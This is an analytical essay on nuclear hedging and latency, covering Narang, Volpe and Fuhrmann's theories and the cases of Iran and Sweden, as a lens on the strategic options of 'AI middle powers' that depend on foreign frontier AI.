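# Strategic options for AI middle powers, in the light of nuclear hedging

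## The basic ideas of nuclear hedging and AI middle powers

Nuclear hedging is a deliberate policy of keeping open the option to build nuclear weapons without building them. Levite and Dalton of the Carnegie Endowment recount in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (2026) that about thirty states explored acquiring nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 1980s. Most of those that came close stopped or reversed course. Some kept the means to build weapons later, and a few received something in return for their restraint, usually from the United States.

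AI middle powers are advanced economies outside the United States and China that host no leading AI developer and so rely on models from abroad. On the surface, their position resembles that of a non-nuclear ally of a nuclear power. Both depend on a stronger state for something they would struggle to replace. That state may stop providing it, and they have to decide how much of a substitute to keep at home.

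### Latency and the hard step

A state has nuclear latency if it has the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but has none. Latency is far more common than nuclear weapons. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32 states that have at some time had the key technology. Ten of these are or were nuclear-armed. Another 17 ran a weapons programme at some point, and the remaining five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) only ever had a nuclear energy industry.

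Such counts depend on how latency is defined. Whitlark and Mehta count a state as latent if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, the two civilian fuel technologies that can also produce weapons material. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), a study of Iran's recent experience, treats latency as a spectrum of technologies and skills. A country with a uranium mine and a research reactor is near the bottom, and one with large fuel plants, relevant military expertise and suitable missiles is near the top. *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw 2022) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's view that "any general measure of 'nuclear latency' is likely to be a chimera".

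Fuel plants are the usual marker because the hard step is producing fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a weapon. Neither occurs naturally in usable form, so a state has to make them in specialised plants. Levite and Dalton describe moving from pilot scale to near-industrial output as challenging, costly and risky. Outsiders can also observe and measure this step more easily than design work or military planning. Analysts therefore tend to measure breakout time, the time a state would need to turn a latent capability into a working one, by how long it would take to produce enough material for a single weapon. Levite and Dalton think this shortcut can be badly misleading because it leaves out the weapon itself, the means of delivery, the military organisation and the political plan. Even well-informed experts acting in good faith can reach quite different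 estimates.

The same plants can serve a power company. Enrichment prepares fuel for reactors, and reprocessing recovers plutonium from used fuel. A government can thus complete the most difficult part of a weapons effort in the open, for energy policy reasons that may be sincere, and its neighbours cannot tell its intentions from the plant itself. A civilian fuel plant can therefore become a diplomatic issue in a way that a coal plant does not. Whitlark and Mehta's statistical analysis of all latent states gives a further reason for suspicion. Alliances, lasting rivalries and economic capacity helped to explain who acquired the technology, while energy needs generally did not. A pattern across 32 states does not establish the motives of any one of them, and the five countries with purely civilian histories are in the same data.

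In April 2015, Iran had some 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and could potentially produce far more enriched uranium than it needed. Yet it relied on outside help to fuel its one power reactor, and Russia was to build and fuel the next ones. Bowen and Moran (2015), in *Living with nuclear hedging*, conclude that the size and pace of the enrichment work made little economic or technical sense, and that this added to doubts about Iran's purpose.

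### From latency to hedging

Hedging differs from latency in its purpose; Bowen and Moran call it "nuclear latency with intent". The concept's standard form comes from *Never Say Never Again*, an earlier article by Levite, one of the Carnegie researchers, from the winter of 2002–03. *Never Say Never Again* set out to explain why the 1960s forecasts of dozens of nuclear-armed states had not come true. Part of the answer was that many governments had chosen a course between pursuing the bomb and rollback, the winding-down of a weapons effort.

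Levite defined nuclear hedging as a government's policy of "maintaining, or at least appearing to maintain, a viable option" to acquire nuclear weapons fairly quickly, within several weeks to a few years, using the state's own technical capacity. "Appearing to maintain" means that a reputation for being able to build the bomb may have some of the same effects as the ability itself. Domestic capacity matters because a foreign supplier could withdraw whatever it provided. The time range covers both a state close to having a weapon and one that has only retained its engineers.

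Bowen and Moran point out that a definition of this kind does not help an outsider recognise a hedger. They propose looking at three kinds of evidence together: the programme itself, including its secrecy and any military involvement; what leaders tell their own public about it; and how diplomats behave once other governments start to worry. Levite and Dalton illustrate the difficulty by comparing proliferation to climbing a mountain. On the lower slopes, casual walkers and climbers bound for the summit share the same path, and nobody can tell them apart. A hedging state has bought some of the climbing gear and gone higher, without committing itself to the peak. A threshold state has reached a camp just below the top, meaning that it could have a first device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one. Levite and Dalton also use "latency" more narrowly than most writers,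 for capabilities that a state has built up without a weapon in mind.

Political scientists disagree about whether hedging benefits a state. Tristan Volpe argues that it wins concessions from other states only within a middle range of nuclear capability, while Matthew Fuhrmann holds that it can deter attack under some conditions. Governments are reconsidering the idea. Politicians in South Korea openly call for nuclear latency, Poland's president has spoken of a security strategy "based on nuclear potential", and in June 2026 Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from its nuclear energy law.

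### Narang's three kinds of hedging

States hedge for different reasons, and the most widely used way to classify hedgers comes from the political scientist Vipin Narang. His 2017 article *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* treats hedging as one of four ways to pursue nuclear weapons, along with sprinting for them, hiding the effort, and building them under a great power's protection. The article also names three kinds of hedging, according to *How Nations Go Nuclear*, Michael Shellenberger's interview with Narang. Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) uses a short series of yes-or-no questions to sort states into the three kinds.

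If a state faces no acute threat to its security, Narang expects technical hedging, in which the state develops nuclear technology without addressing whether to build weapons. Shaw's review of the book quotes this stance as "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never". Brazil in recent decades fits fairly well. Its navy has long run a fuel programme that many observers regard as a latent capability. In Pilat (2014), *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, the report of a workshop in Washington, one participant argues that Brazil has no security issues and that only an Argentine bomb could push it towards building its own. Brazil fits less well in earlier years, when it also prepared shafts for nuclear tests that it never carried out.

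A state that faces an acute threat but has a great power's formal promise of protection becomes an insurance hedger. Its position is "explicitly not now, but explicitly in the future if X happens", where X is typically the loss of the protector. Japan is Narang's leading example. It is covered by American extended deterrence, a nuclear power's promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. In Narang's account, Japan's leaders hint at building their own bomb whenever that promise looks unreliable. Whitlark and Mehta, however, describe Japan's aims as purely civilian.

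If a threatened state has no protector, its strategy depends on whether its politicians agree that it should have the bomb. If they agree, it stops hedging and pursues the weapon. If they don't, it becomes a hard hedger, staying close to the decision and saying "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never". Sweden, which was outside NATO and faced the Soviet Union alone, hedged in this way and worked on a weapons option until the late 1960s. According to *Seeking The Bomb* (Switzer, 2024), a review that shares the book's title, Sweden held back because Swedes could not agree on whether a bomb would make them safer, not because of technical trouble or foreign interference. South Korea falls outside the hedging group, since Switzer's summary places it among the states whose only route to the bomb was to hide their work on it.

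Switzer has two complaints about this scheme. First, it is partly circular, because a state usually starts thinking about nuclear weapons when it feels threatened, and the scheme's first question is whether it feels threatened. Second, and more damaging, a state's behaviour depends on whether its leaders believe their protector will keep its promise, even when there is a signed treaty. This makes protection a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question, and the answer can change with an election. Switzer therefore calls the theory a heuristic and not a testable model, which seems fair. It is still a good guide to what to ask about a particular country.

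### What the treaty allows and what inspectors check

Nuclear hedging is largely legal. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges members without nuclear weapons "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. Those members must also accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. In exchange, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-armed members must help them obtain it.

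The treaty's gaps matter as much to a hedger as its prohibitions. It does not define "manufacture" or stop a state from producing and storing weapons-usable material under inspection, and a member may withdraw on national security grounds with ninety days' notice. A government could in principle build a fuel plant, stockpile material, give notice and keep both. Levite and Dalton argue that the negotiators understood this, and that the ambiguity helped persuade states to join, because many would give up nuclear weapons only if they could still build them in an emergency. Participants in Pilat's workshop likewise recognised that the treaty allows latency and hedging. The outer limit of permitted hedging is vague, though Levite and Dalton would say that a state within hours or days of assembling a weapon has passed it.

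The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Under a safeguards agreement, a state reports what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find. Between visits, they monitor the material with tamper-proof seals and cameras. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives them wider powers to look for material and activities that a state has not declared. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol in force.

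According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, safeguards aim for timely detection of any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material, and to deter diversion through the risk of early discovery. If diversion is detected, other governments have to decide how to respond. The IAEA's remit covers only nuclear material and related activities, and no international body has a formal mandate to monitor the rest of a weapons programme. Inspection can even suit a hedging state, because it reassures neighbours and officially confirms the state's capabilities.

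### Which states are AI middle powers

An AI middle power is an advanced economy or bloc, other than the United States or China, that hosts no leading developer of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) but has other assets relevant to AI. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for research proposals, sets no fixed list but gives as examples the United Kingdom, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, and blocs like the European Union.

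The AI policy writer Anton Leicht confines the term "AI middle powers" to the "most advanced economies" outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) drops the test of wealth and includes any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over how others deploy and regulate the models. Kenya and Nigeria therefore qualify, and they are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the paper's sample. The paper takes its threshold for a frontier developer, more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, from a 2025 Californian law. France and Canada are borderline cases because France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models, though outside estimates suggest neither had crossed that threshold by the end of July 2026.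 The broader definition suits a survey of legislation, while the narrower one suits questions about who could build a substitute model or withhold a vital component, since both require money and industry.

AI middle powers lack the leading developers and most of the compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. As Schwab and colleagues put it, each must govern models from companies it cannot license or tax. But some are home to firms that the chip supply chain depends on. Middle powers also have capital to invest, large markets that developers want to sell into, and researchers whom developers want to hire. They have capable regulators and a record of using them. The EU passed the first binding rules aimed at frontier AI companies, and the United Kingdom founded the first AI safety institute, which other governments copied.

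### Insurance, bargaining power and influence over safety

Debate about what to do with these assets often conflates aims that have different requirements. One aim is to insure against losing access to AI, so that a country's hospitals, firms and armed forces keep working if a foreign state or company cuts them off. This requires AI latency, the ability to build or deploy a good-enough substitute model quickly, which provides that insurance whether or not it impresses anyone abroad.

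Bargaining power over access, by contrast, depends on what the supplier believes. The state must be able to harm or benefit the supplier in a way the supplier cares about. It must also give assurance, a believable promise that it will not carry out its threat if the supplier complies. An asset that provides bargaining power can be useless as a fallback when access is cut off, and the reverse is also true. A country that makes an irreplaceable part for chip factories may have a strong negotiating position, but the part cannot do the work of the AI models it loses access to. A modest national model might keep public services running without influencing decisions in Washington.

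Influence over safety means having a say in how developers test, restrain and release their models, including models that the state itself will never use. A government could have guaranteed access on excellent terms and still have no say in whether a dangerous system goes on the market. The aims can even conflict. A state that has fought for early access to each new model has less reason to ask for a delay, and one that builds a rival model to gain independence adds another developer to the race. The nuclear bargains offer less guidance on influence over safety than on access. According to Switzer, West Germany used its position to obtain American nuclear weapons on loan, and according to Shaw, Japan used its position to obtain renewed promises of protection. Neither concession amounts to a say in how carefully the United States handled its own arsenal.

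Can a middle power use reserve compute, researchers, chip-supply firms, markets and alliances to secure access to frontier AI? Whether any of these also give it a say in how safely American and Chinese developers build that AI is a separate question.

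## What research finds about the gains and risks of nuclear latency

Nuclear latency might bring a state concessions from other governments or protect it from attack. Most of the evidence on concessions comes from a few diplomatic histories. The evidence on protection is largely statistical, and researchers using similar data have reached opposite conclusions.

### Why a small capability can buy more than a large one

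In *Proliferation Persuasion*, Volpe (2015) studied governments that threatened to acquire nuclear weapons unless another state, usually the United States, met a demand. Using a threat to make another state act, rather than to deter it from acting, is called compellence. Volpe counts a case only if the government linked its nuclear plans to a specific demand and had already mastered enrichment or reprocessing. Seven countries qualify: Italy, West Germany, Japan, Pakistan, North Korea, Libya and Iran.

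The United States might make concessions to keep another country from getting the bomb because a nuclear-armed adversary is much harder to coerce or invade. A nuclear-armed ally can also drag the United States into a war, and it leaves the United States less freedom of action.

A threat to build nuclear weapons works only if the target believes it. A state without a fuel plant is years from a weapon, which gives others the time and motive to stop it. When South Korea tried to bargain in 1975 with only contracts for French equipment, American pressure forced it to cancel them. The threat is more credible once a plant is running. It is also more credible in one respect than a threat to use nuclear weapons, which could be suicidal to carry out. A latent state only has to continue its work, and the other side must act to prevent it from building a weapon.

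The target must also believe that concessions will stop the programme. A government may sincerely promise restraint and then change its mind after an election or a new threat from a neighbour. To be convincing, it has to ensure that breaking the promise would hurt it, and Volpe describes several ways to do this. The state can accept limits that lengthen its breakout time, which gives others time to detect cheating and respond. It can leave its plants above ground, exposed to attack, or depend on foreign suppliers who would cut it off. It can build a domestic coalition that benefits from the deal. It can also bring in an outside guarantor, though the guarantor may do less than hoped. Washington wanted China to use its oil supplies to discipline North Korea, but China responded mildly to the North's first nuclear test in 2006.

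These assurances become harder to give as the programme grows. A state with one new plant can freeze it and still be a long way from a weapon, but a state that can produce a bomb's worth of material at short notice has to make deep cuts and admit intrusive inspectors. By then, more people at home would also lose from a deal, including scientists who have built careers on the programme and officials who control its budget. Each new facility also makes the others more useful. Volpe thinks this may explain why a government that does not firmly want the bomb could still refuse to trade its programme away.

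More capability therefore strengthens the threat and weakens the promise. Volpe concludes that bargaining power peaks when a state first gains enrichment or reprocessing. In *Atomic Leverage* (2017), he tested this on South Korea, Japan and North Korea and found that bargaining power peaked at the same technical point in each.

### A worked illustration

The invented numbers below illustrate what the argument depends on. Suppose an ally's bomb would do its patron 100 units of harm. The patron will offer concessions worth up to that harm multiplied by the chance that the ally builds a bomb without a deal. The ally's gain is the value of those concessions minus what it must give up to make its promise believable. For simplicity, suppose also that the promise removes the whole risk and that the ally gets the most the patron would offer.

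| Ally's capability | Chance of a bomb without a deal | Most the patron would pay | Price of assurance | Ally's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fuel plant | 5% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| First working plant | 40% | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| A bomb's worth of material at short notice | 80% | 80 | 65 | 15 |

Between the second row and the third, the patron's maximum payment rises by 40 units while the price of assurance rises by 55, so the ally does best by stopping at its first plant. If assurance at the highest level cost only 30, the ally would keep 50 units and do better by continuing to that level. Volpe's conclusion therefore holds only if, beyond some point, the price of assurance rises faster than the patron's fear.

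The patron's view of proliferation matters just as much. If the patron puts the cost of an allied bomb at 20 units instead of 100, the first plant is worth at most 8 units in concessions, less than the 10 that assurance costs, and the ally doesn't gain in any row of the table. This could happen in practice. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, points out that Donald Trump has previously endorsed a Japanese bomb. If that became American policy, Japan could no longer gain anything from Washington by hinting that it might build one.

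### How well the cases fit

Volpe sorts episodes by the strength of the threat and the promise. Moderate threats with strong promises worked for Italy in the 1960s, West Germany in 1969, Japan in 1972 (the return of Okinawa), North Korea in 1994 and Libya in 2003. Moderate threats with weak promises led to deadlock, as with North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2005. Severe threats with weak promises led to punishment, as with North Korea in 2006 and Iran in 2009. He considers combining a severe threat with a strong promise possible but demanding, and his one example is Iran in 2013.

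The pattern is persuasive, but success here means reaching a deal, and some of the deals did not last. In 1994 North Korea agreed to give up its plutonium programme in return for energy aid. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a weapon four years later. Pakistan offered restraint in exchange for American military aid but eventually built the bomb. Pakistan is one of Volpe's seven bargaining countries but does not appear in his chart of outcomes.

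The stronger side also has to give assurances. A state that trades away its capability needs to believe that the stronger side will keep providing the agreed benefits and will not attack it later. Libya gave up its enrichment equipment in exchange for sanctions relief, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped to overthrow its government. Volpe advises Washington to deliver the promised benefits for as long as an agreement lasts, but most of his theory concerns the weaker side's promise.

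He also leaves out states that had the technology but never made an explicit demand, such as Argentina, Brazil and Iraq. His cases can therefore indicate which bargaining attempts succeed, but not how often latency benefits the states that have it.

### Deterrence without a weapon

In March 1977, the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He added that whether it had to do so "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". At the time, Yugoslavia had research reactors and a small reprocessing facility. Fuhrmann (2024) opens *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* with this warning, asks whether such threats work, and distinguishes three ways they might.

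In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to acquire nuclear weapons but not necessarily to use them. Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser did this in 1961, when he said Egypt would obtain the bomb at any cost if Israel built one. The threat is fairly easy to believe, but the punishment is mild compared with a nuclear strike. The threat also works only if the rival thinks the state will stay non-nuclear in return for its restraint, since a rival that expects the state to get the bomb anyway gains nothing by holding back.

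In deterrence by delayed attack, the state goes further and threatens to build a weapon during a war and use it. Fuhrmann's example is Japan, which American military intelligence judged in 1999 to be capable of building a crude device within a year. An attacker would have to consider that a long war with Japan might become nuclear.

Deterrence by doubt relies on uncertainty about whether the state already has a bomb. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander Norman Schwarzkopf worried that Iraq might have a nuclear device. It did not, although Saddam Hussein had ordered a crash effort to build one. The coalition attacked anyway, so the episode shows that attackers may consider latency, but not that it can change their decision.

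Fuhrmann identifies three obstacles to all of these strategies:

- **Delay.** An attacker may not think far enough ahead to see the danger, or may expect to win the war or destroy the plants before a weapon is ready. Leaders also give less weight to distant costs, especially costs that a successor will have to bear.
- **The cost of carrying out the threat.** Building the bomb is expensive and can bring sanctions and estrangement from allies. Using it would be far worse. A state can also play this card only once.
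- **Instability.** A rival may strike first or start its own weapons programme. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants to prevent a bomb.

To succeed despite these obstacles, he argues, a state needs an enrichment or reprocessing plant that its rivals know about, which shortens the delay and signals that it is serious. In the early 1980s, Belgium could probably have built a bomb about as fast as Argentina, but only Argentina had an active programme to make fissile material, and only Argentina worried other governments. The stakes must also be high enough to justify going nuclear. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, nobody could have expected Japan to build a bomb in response.

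The last condition is restraint, meaning that others must believe the state is not already racing for a weapon. A restrained programme may include some exploration of the nuclear option. Fuhrmann defines a programme as unrestrained when the leadership has decided to build the bomb, gives the work high priority with broad domestic support, and does not intend to turn back. Restraint reduces the risk of a preventive attack and keeps deterrence by proliferation possible, but it removes most of the uncertainty that deterrence by doubt requires, so a state cannot fully use all three strategies at once.

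Fuhrmann and Volpe agree that reassurance matters, but they disagree about how hard it becomes as a state gets closer to a bomb. Fuhrmann holds that being technically closer improves deterrence, and that even an advanced state can show restraint by complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and avoiding purely military work. Japan's case supports this view, since it combines a large capability with a widely trusted promise not to build nuclear weapons. But Volpe's account also fits Japan, which he says made a firm commitment while its programme was young and expanded the programme afterwards. This suggests that a state will find it easier to earn trust before it builds a large capability than after.

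### What the statistics show

In a talk on his book *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) describes the data he collected to test the theory. He and his collaborators identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries, from laboratories to commercial plants. One test follows pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010 and uses the similarity of their United Nations votes to measure how closely their foreign policies align.

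Latent states differ from other states in many ways besides latency, so a simple comparison would mislead. Fuhrmann used matching and weighting to find comparable pairs. He then used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a pair's voting after one rival becomes latent and subtracts the change over the same period in the comparison pairs. This removes fixed differences between the groups and trends that affect everyone.

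A newly latent state's alignment with its rival improved by 8 to 12% for at least the first six years if its programme was restrained, but worsened by 10 to 32% if the programme was unrestrained. Other tests in the book link latency with restraint to fewer international crises and a lower risk that rivals seek nuclear weapons. They also link it, after a short delay, to more American troops stationed with the allies that acquire it.

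These results fit the theory, but the gain in alignment is modest, and a government can vote more like its rival at the UN without conceding anything important. Fuhrmann gives the statistics less weight than his twenty case studies because the theory is about perceptions, while his data cover what the latent state was doing. Officials in the same government can disagree about a programme's purpose, as Israelis have over Iran's. Causation could also run the other way in the unrestrained cases, since a state may race for a bomb because its relations with a rival are already deteriorating. The method cannot fully separate that decline from the effect of the plant.

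*The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (Mehta and Whitlark, 2017) examined a range of military and bargaining outcomes. It found that latency did not protect states from violent disputes and made them more likely to face American sanctions. An earlier study by Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach had found that latency reduced attacks on latent states. *When personalism matters* (2024) notes that researchers also disagree about whether latent states start more conflicts.

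The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A state can suffer sanctions from Washington while a regional rival treats it more carefully, so both findings could be true. How the studies treat states' intentions matters more. Mehta and Whitlark's main finding is about latency in general, whereas Fuhrmann separates restrained from unrestrained programmes. If half of all latent states gained 10% on some measure and the other half lost 20%, pooling them would show an average loss of 5% and hide the gains. Fuhrmann argues that studies that pool states this way may not test the theory fairly, a criticism that also applies to his own earlier work with Tkach.

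Fuhrmann's approach has a weakness, however. Judging restraint means judging a state's intentions, and after an attack analysts may be tempted to conclude that the victim had not shown enough restraint. Fuhrmann also accepts that latency may fail even when all his conditions hold, because the attacker may be reckless or may want its goal badly enough to attack anyway. This is realistic, but it means that few individual failures could count against the theory.

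Secrecy is an easier dividing line to observe. *Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, 2022) used event data, which are coded records of interactions between governments, to study how the United States behaved towards latent states. Openly declared laboratory-scale plants were associated with more American offers of cooperation. The United States made fewer offers when states tried to hide their plants, whether at laboratory scale or at the larger pilot scale. Washington may be trying to win over states with small, visible programmes before they go further, which would fit Volpe's claim that early capability brings the most benefit. But an offer of cooperation is not a concession, and Whitlark and Mehta suggest that latent states may be less willing to respond in kind, given America's long record of opposing nuclear programmes.

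None of these studies fully isolates the effect of latency, because states choose whether to become latent and their rivalries and alliances influence that choice. A state with a dangerous rival is more likely to be attacked whether or not it has a fuel plant, which can make latency look useless or harmful. An American ally is more likely both to receive help and to operate its plant openly, which can make open latency look rewarding. Matching corrects for such differences only where researchers can measure them.

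The data also leave out some of the most informative cases. If outsiders stop a state before it finishes a plant, the state may never be recorded as latent, so its failure is not counted. Latency may also have deterred attacks that leaders considered only in private, and those successes may leave no record. The list of latent states may itself be incomplete, as Fuhrmann says he cannot be sure that he found every plant, especially recent ones.

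### Iran

These arguments apply to Iran, which kept its latency for years and then came under attack. Iran began its nuclear effort in the 1980s, and strong evidence indicates that it had a weapons programme in the 1990s. In August 2002, the world learned of a secret enrichment complex at Natanz. Analysts disagree about Iran's intentions after 2003, but some of its leaders clearly saw enrichment as protection. The former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said in 2005 that once Iran mastered the fuel cycle, its neighbours would see that attacking it was foolhardy.

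Volpe's theory describes the diplomacy that followed fairly well. European governments offered security assurances in 2003 to find out whether Iran would freeze and give up its sensitive technology, but the talks had stalled by 2005. In 2009, Iran accepted and then abandoned a plan to exchange enriched uranium for reactor fuel, and the Obama administration turned to sanctions. By then Iran could produce a bomb's worth of material quickly, so the United States demanded a much larger rollback than before. Iran's advanced programme still won concessions in the 2015 nuclear deal, which relieved sanctions and allowed some enrichment, but Iran had to accept substantial limits and close monitoring in return.

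Mehta and Whitlark predicted in 2017 that latency would do Iran's economy and security more harm than good, even under the 2015 nuclear deal. In 2019 they wrote that Iran had arguably suffered less for its path than Iraq and Syria, whose nuclear sites had been bombed, and that other states might copy Iran. The United States had withdrawn from the deal in 2018, and Iran later moved closer to a weapon.

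In April 2025, Fuhrmann judged that Iran's technology was well suited to latent deterrence, but that a promise of restraint was not very credible because some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was determined to build the bomb. Iran could still deter by delayed attack or by doubt if it convinced its enemies that enough of the programme would survive a first strike. He thought this might be easier than it seemed, because Iran could disperse and hide its centrifuges and uranium. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States bombed Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain.

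All three theories can account for the attack. On Volpe's account, Iran combined a severe threat with a weak promise. On Fuhrmann's, its enemies did not believe in its restraint. On Mehta and Whitlark's, latency had again failed to deter. The bombing does little to settle which theory is right, but it weakens one argument in Fuhrmann's book. He suggested that operating fuel plants are unattractive targets because they are usually dispersed, sometimes buried, and liable to release radioactive material. Iran's plants had all of these features, and two powerful air forces struck them anyway. But Iran had been enriching uranium since 2006. Fear that an attack would make Iran rush to build a bomb may have contributed to the long delay, alongside diplomacy and doubts about whether bombing would work. The record does not show how much that fear mattered.

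### Who could still benefit

In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (August 2026), Fuhrmann calls latent deterrence a "rocky and uncertain" path but keeps his three conditions for it: the means to make fissile material, reassurance and high stakes. He still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed, because all three can make the material and few outsiders, if any, think they are racing to build a bomb.

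These are stable, rich countries with American protection, and the prospects are worse for some that feel more exposed. In his 2025 assessment, Fuhrmann described Poland's chances as bleak because it has no enrichment or reprocessing, and he saw little near-term value in latency for Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania. South Korea fell in between, with a credible record of restraint but only laboratory-scale work. Building the missing capability would be slow. Countries that succeeded with centrifuge enrichment took an average of fifteen years to build a large plant. Volpe's account implies that a state is most vulnerable to outside pressure before its first plant works.

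## Sweden, which kept a weapons option and then gave it up

Sweden, which was neutral during the Cold War, worked towards a nuclear weapon for more than twenty years without deciding to build one. Its governments put off the decision several times. By the time they ruled the bomb out in 1968, few people in Swedish politics or the armed forces still wanted it. The historian Thomas Jonter has reconstructed much of this history from declassified archives and interviews with people who worked on the weapons research.

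### Reactors with two purposes

Within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, Sweden's military leaders asked FOA, the new defence research institute, for a report on the atomic bomb. According to Jonter's *Nuclear Weapons Research in Sweden*, the main aim was to learn how to protect the country from nuclear attack, but FOA also wanted to know from the start whether Sweden could make a bomb. Its first report on that question, in 1948, was optimistic. The work would be very expensive, but Swedish science was fairly advanced and the country had large deposits of low-grade uranium.

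Civilian nuclear power had wide support too. In 1947 the government created a company, AB Atomenergi, to develop it. The state held four-sevenths of the shares, and 24 companies, mainly in energy, mining, steel and engineering, held the rest. Two years later FOA and AB Atomenergi divided the work. FOA would lead the weapons research, and the company would build reactors and a reprocessing plant. Jonter (2019), in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, describes a civilian programme designed so that it could easily support weapons production if the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, ever voted for it.

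The planners wanted to be self-sufficient. The United States tightly controlled exports of nuclear material, and enriching uranium at home looked too costly and difficult. They therefore chose reactors that use heavy water, a rare form of water that allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, which Sweden could extract from its own shale. Heavy water was harder to obtain. AB Atomenergi expected to buy it from Norway and looked for ways to do so without inspections by the seller. It also hoped to build a production plant at Ljungaverk, in northern Sweden, but never did.

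For about a decade, the same reactors suited both energy policy and the weapons option, which looked cheap because much of the spending had a civilian justification. By 1955 FOA had concluded that Sweden could build a nuclear weapon if it had the plutonium. Its scientists planned for an arsenal of 100 tactical weapons for battlefield use.

### A party that could not agree

Until 1954 only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed these plans. That year the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, published a report calling for nuclear weapons. He wanted them mainly for use against an invading army, though he thought they might also deter an attack. The political parties now had to take a position. By 1955 the Conservatives were in favour, the Liberals leaned in favour but had not committed themselves, and the Centre Party was undecided.

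The governing Social Democrats were divided over whether to acquire the bomb. Their women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, became its strongest opponent. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first favoured acquiring it, but he also had to hold the party together. He had studied physics at university, read scientific papers on nuclear research and took advice from an old college friend, a physics professor.

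In February 1956 Erlander asked the party's board to postpone the decision. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about what production would require, and that a Swedish decision to build the bomb would complicate disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The board agreed to wait until 1958, but Thorsson and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, left the meeting in protest.

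In 1958 the government kept postponing a decision on nuclear weapons by dividing research into two programmes. The "device programme" would design a weapon, and the "protection programme" would study civil defence and other countries' nuclear capabilities. The government recommended protection research, and the Riksdag funded it that July. Even the Conservatives, who wanted tactical nuclear weapons, did not press for a final decision. At the end of 1959, a Social Democratic committee that included supporters and opponents of a Swedish bomb concluded that the Riksdag could wait until at least the mid-1960s to decide.

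This policy became known as "freedom of action". The committee had ruled out research aimed directly at manufacturing nuclear weapons, but it had struggled to separate offensive from defensive research, and FOA went on studying weapon design and estimating production costs. Jonter concludes that protection research was in practice a cover for preparations that would let Sweden move quickly if the policy changed.

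Postponing the decision kept the Social Democrats together because it gave supporters of the bomb time to continue the technical preparations and opponents time to campaign.

### Why support fell away

In 1958, 21 prominent authors, academics and church leaders signed a petition against the bomb that grew into a national movement. Its organisers barred communists from speaking at its events so that opponents and the press could not use them to discredit it. From 1954 to 1959, Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on whether Sweden should acquire nuclear weapons. Between 1957 and 1965, public support for acquiring them fell from 40% to 17%, and opposition rose from 36% to 69%.

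The armed forces also lost enthusiasm over the same years. The Kennedy administration was moving away from massive retaliation, the doctrine of answering an attack immediately with nuclear strikes, and Swedish planners began to see a smaller role for nuclear weapons. The army and navy feared that the air force would get most of the nuclear budget, while the air force feared losing funding for the new fighter aircraft it was developing. In 1965 the commander-in-chief called the decision a political matter and asked only for research funds.

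*Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo* (2026), from the Polish research centre OSW, puts more weight on cost than Jonter does. It says a neutral state could not keep paying for both nuclear weapons and large conventional forces. The quarrels between the armed services support this, since each stood to lose if the bomb programme went ahead.

### Cheap American fuel

The United States also made the Swedish reactors harder to justify. At the end of the 1950s, it cut the export price of enriched uranium, the fuel for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water. The United States preferred these reactors because weapons-grade material is harder to obtain from their spent fuel than from the spent fuel of heavy-water reactors. Buyers also had to agree not to use the uranium for weapons, and supplier countries could insist on inspections.

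At the new price, heavy-water reactors looked too expensive for generating power, and Sweden switched to light-water plants. One heavy-water station, at Ågesta near Stockholm, ran for ten years, using heavy water from Norway and the United States for civilian purposes only. AB Atomenergi nearly finished another at Marviken but never loaded it with fuel.

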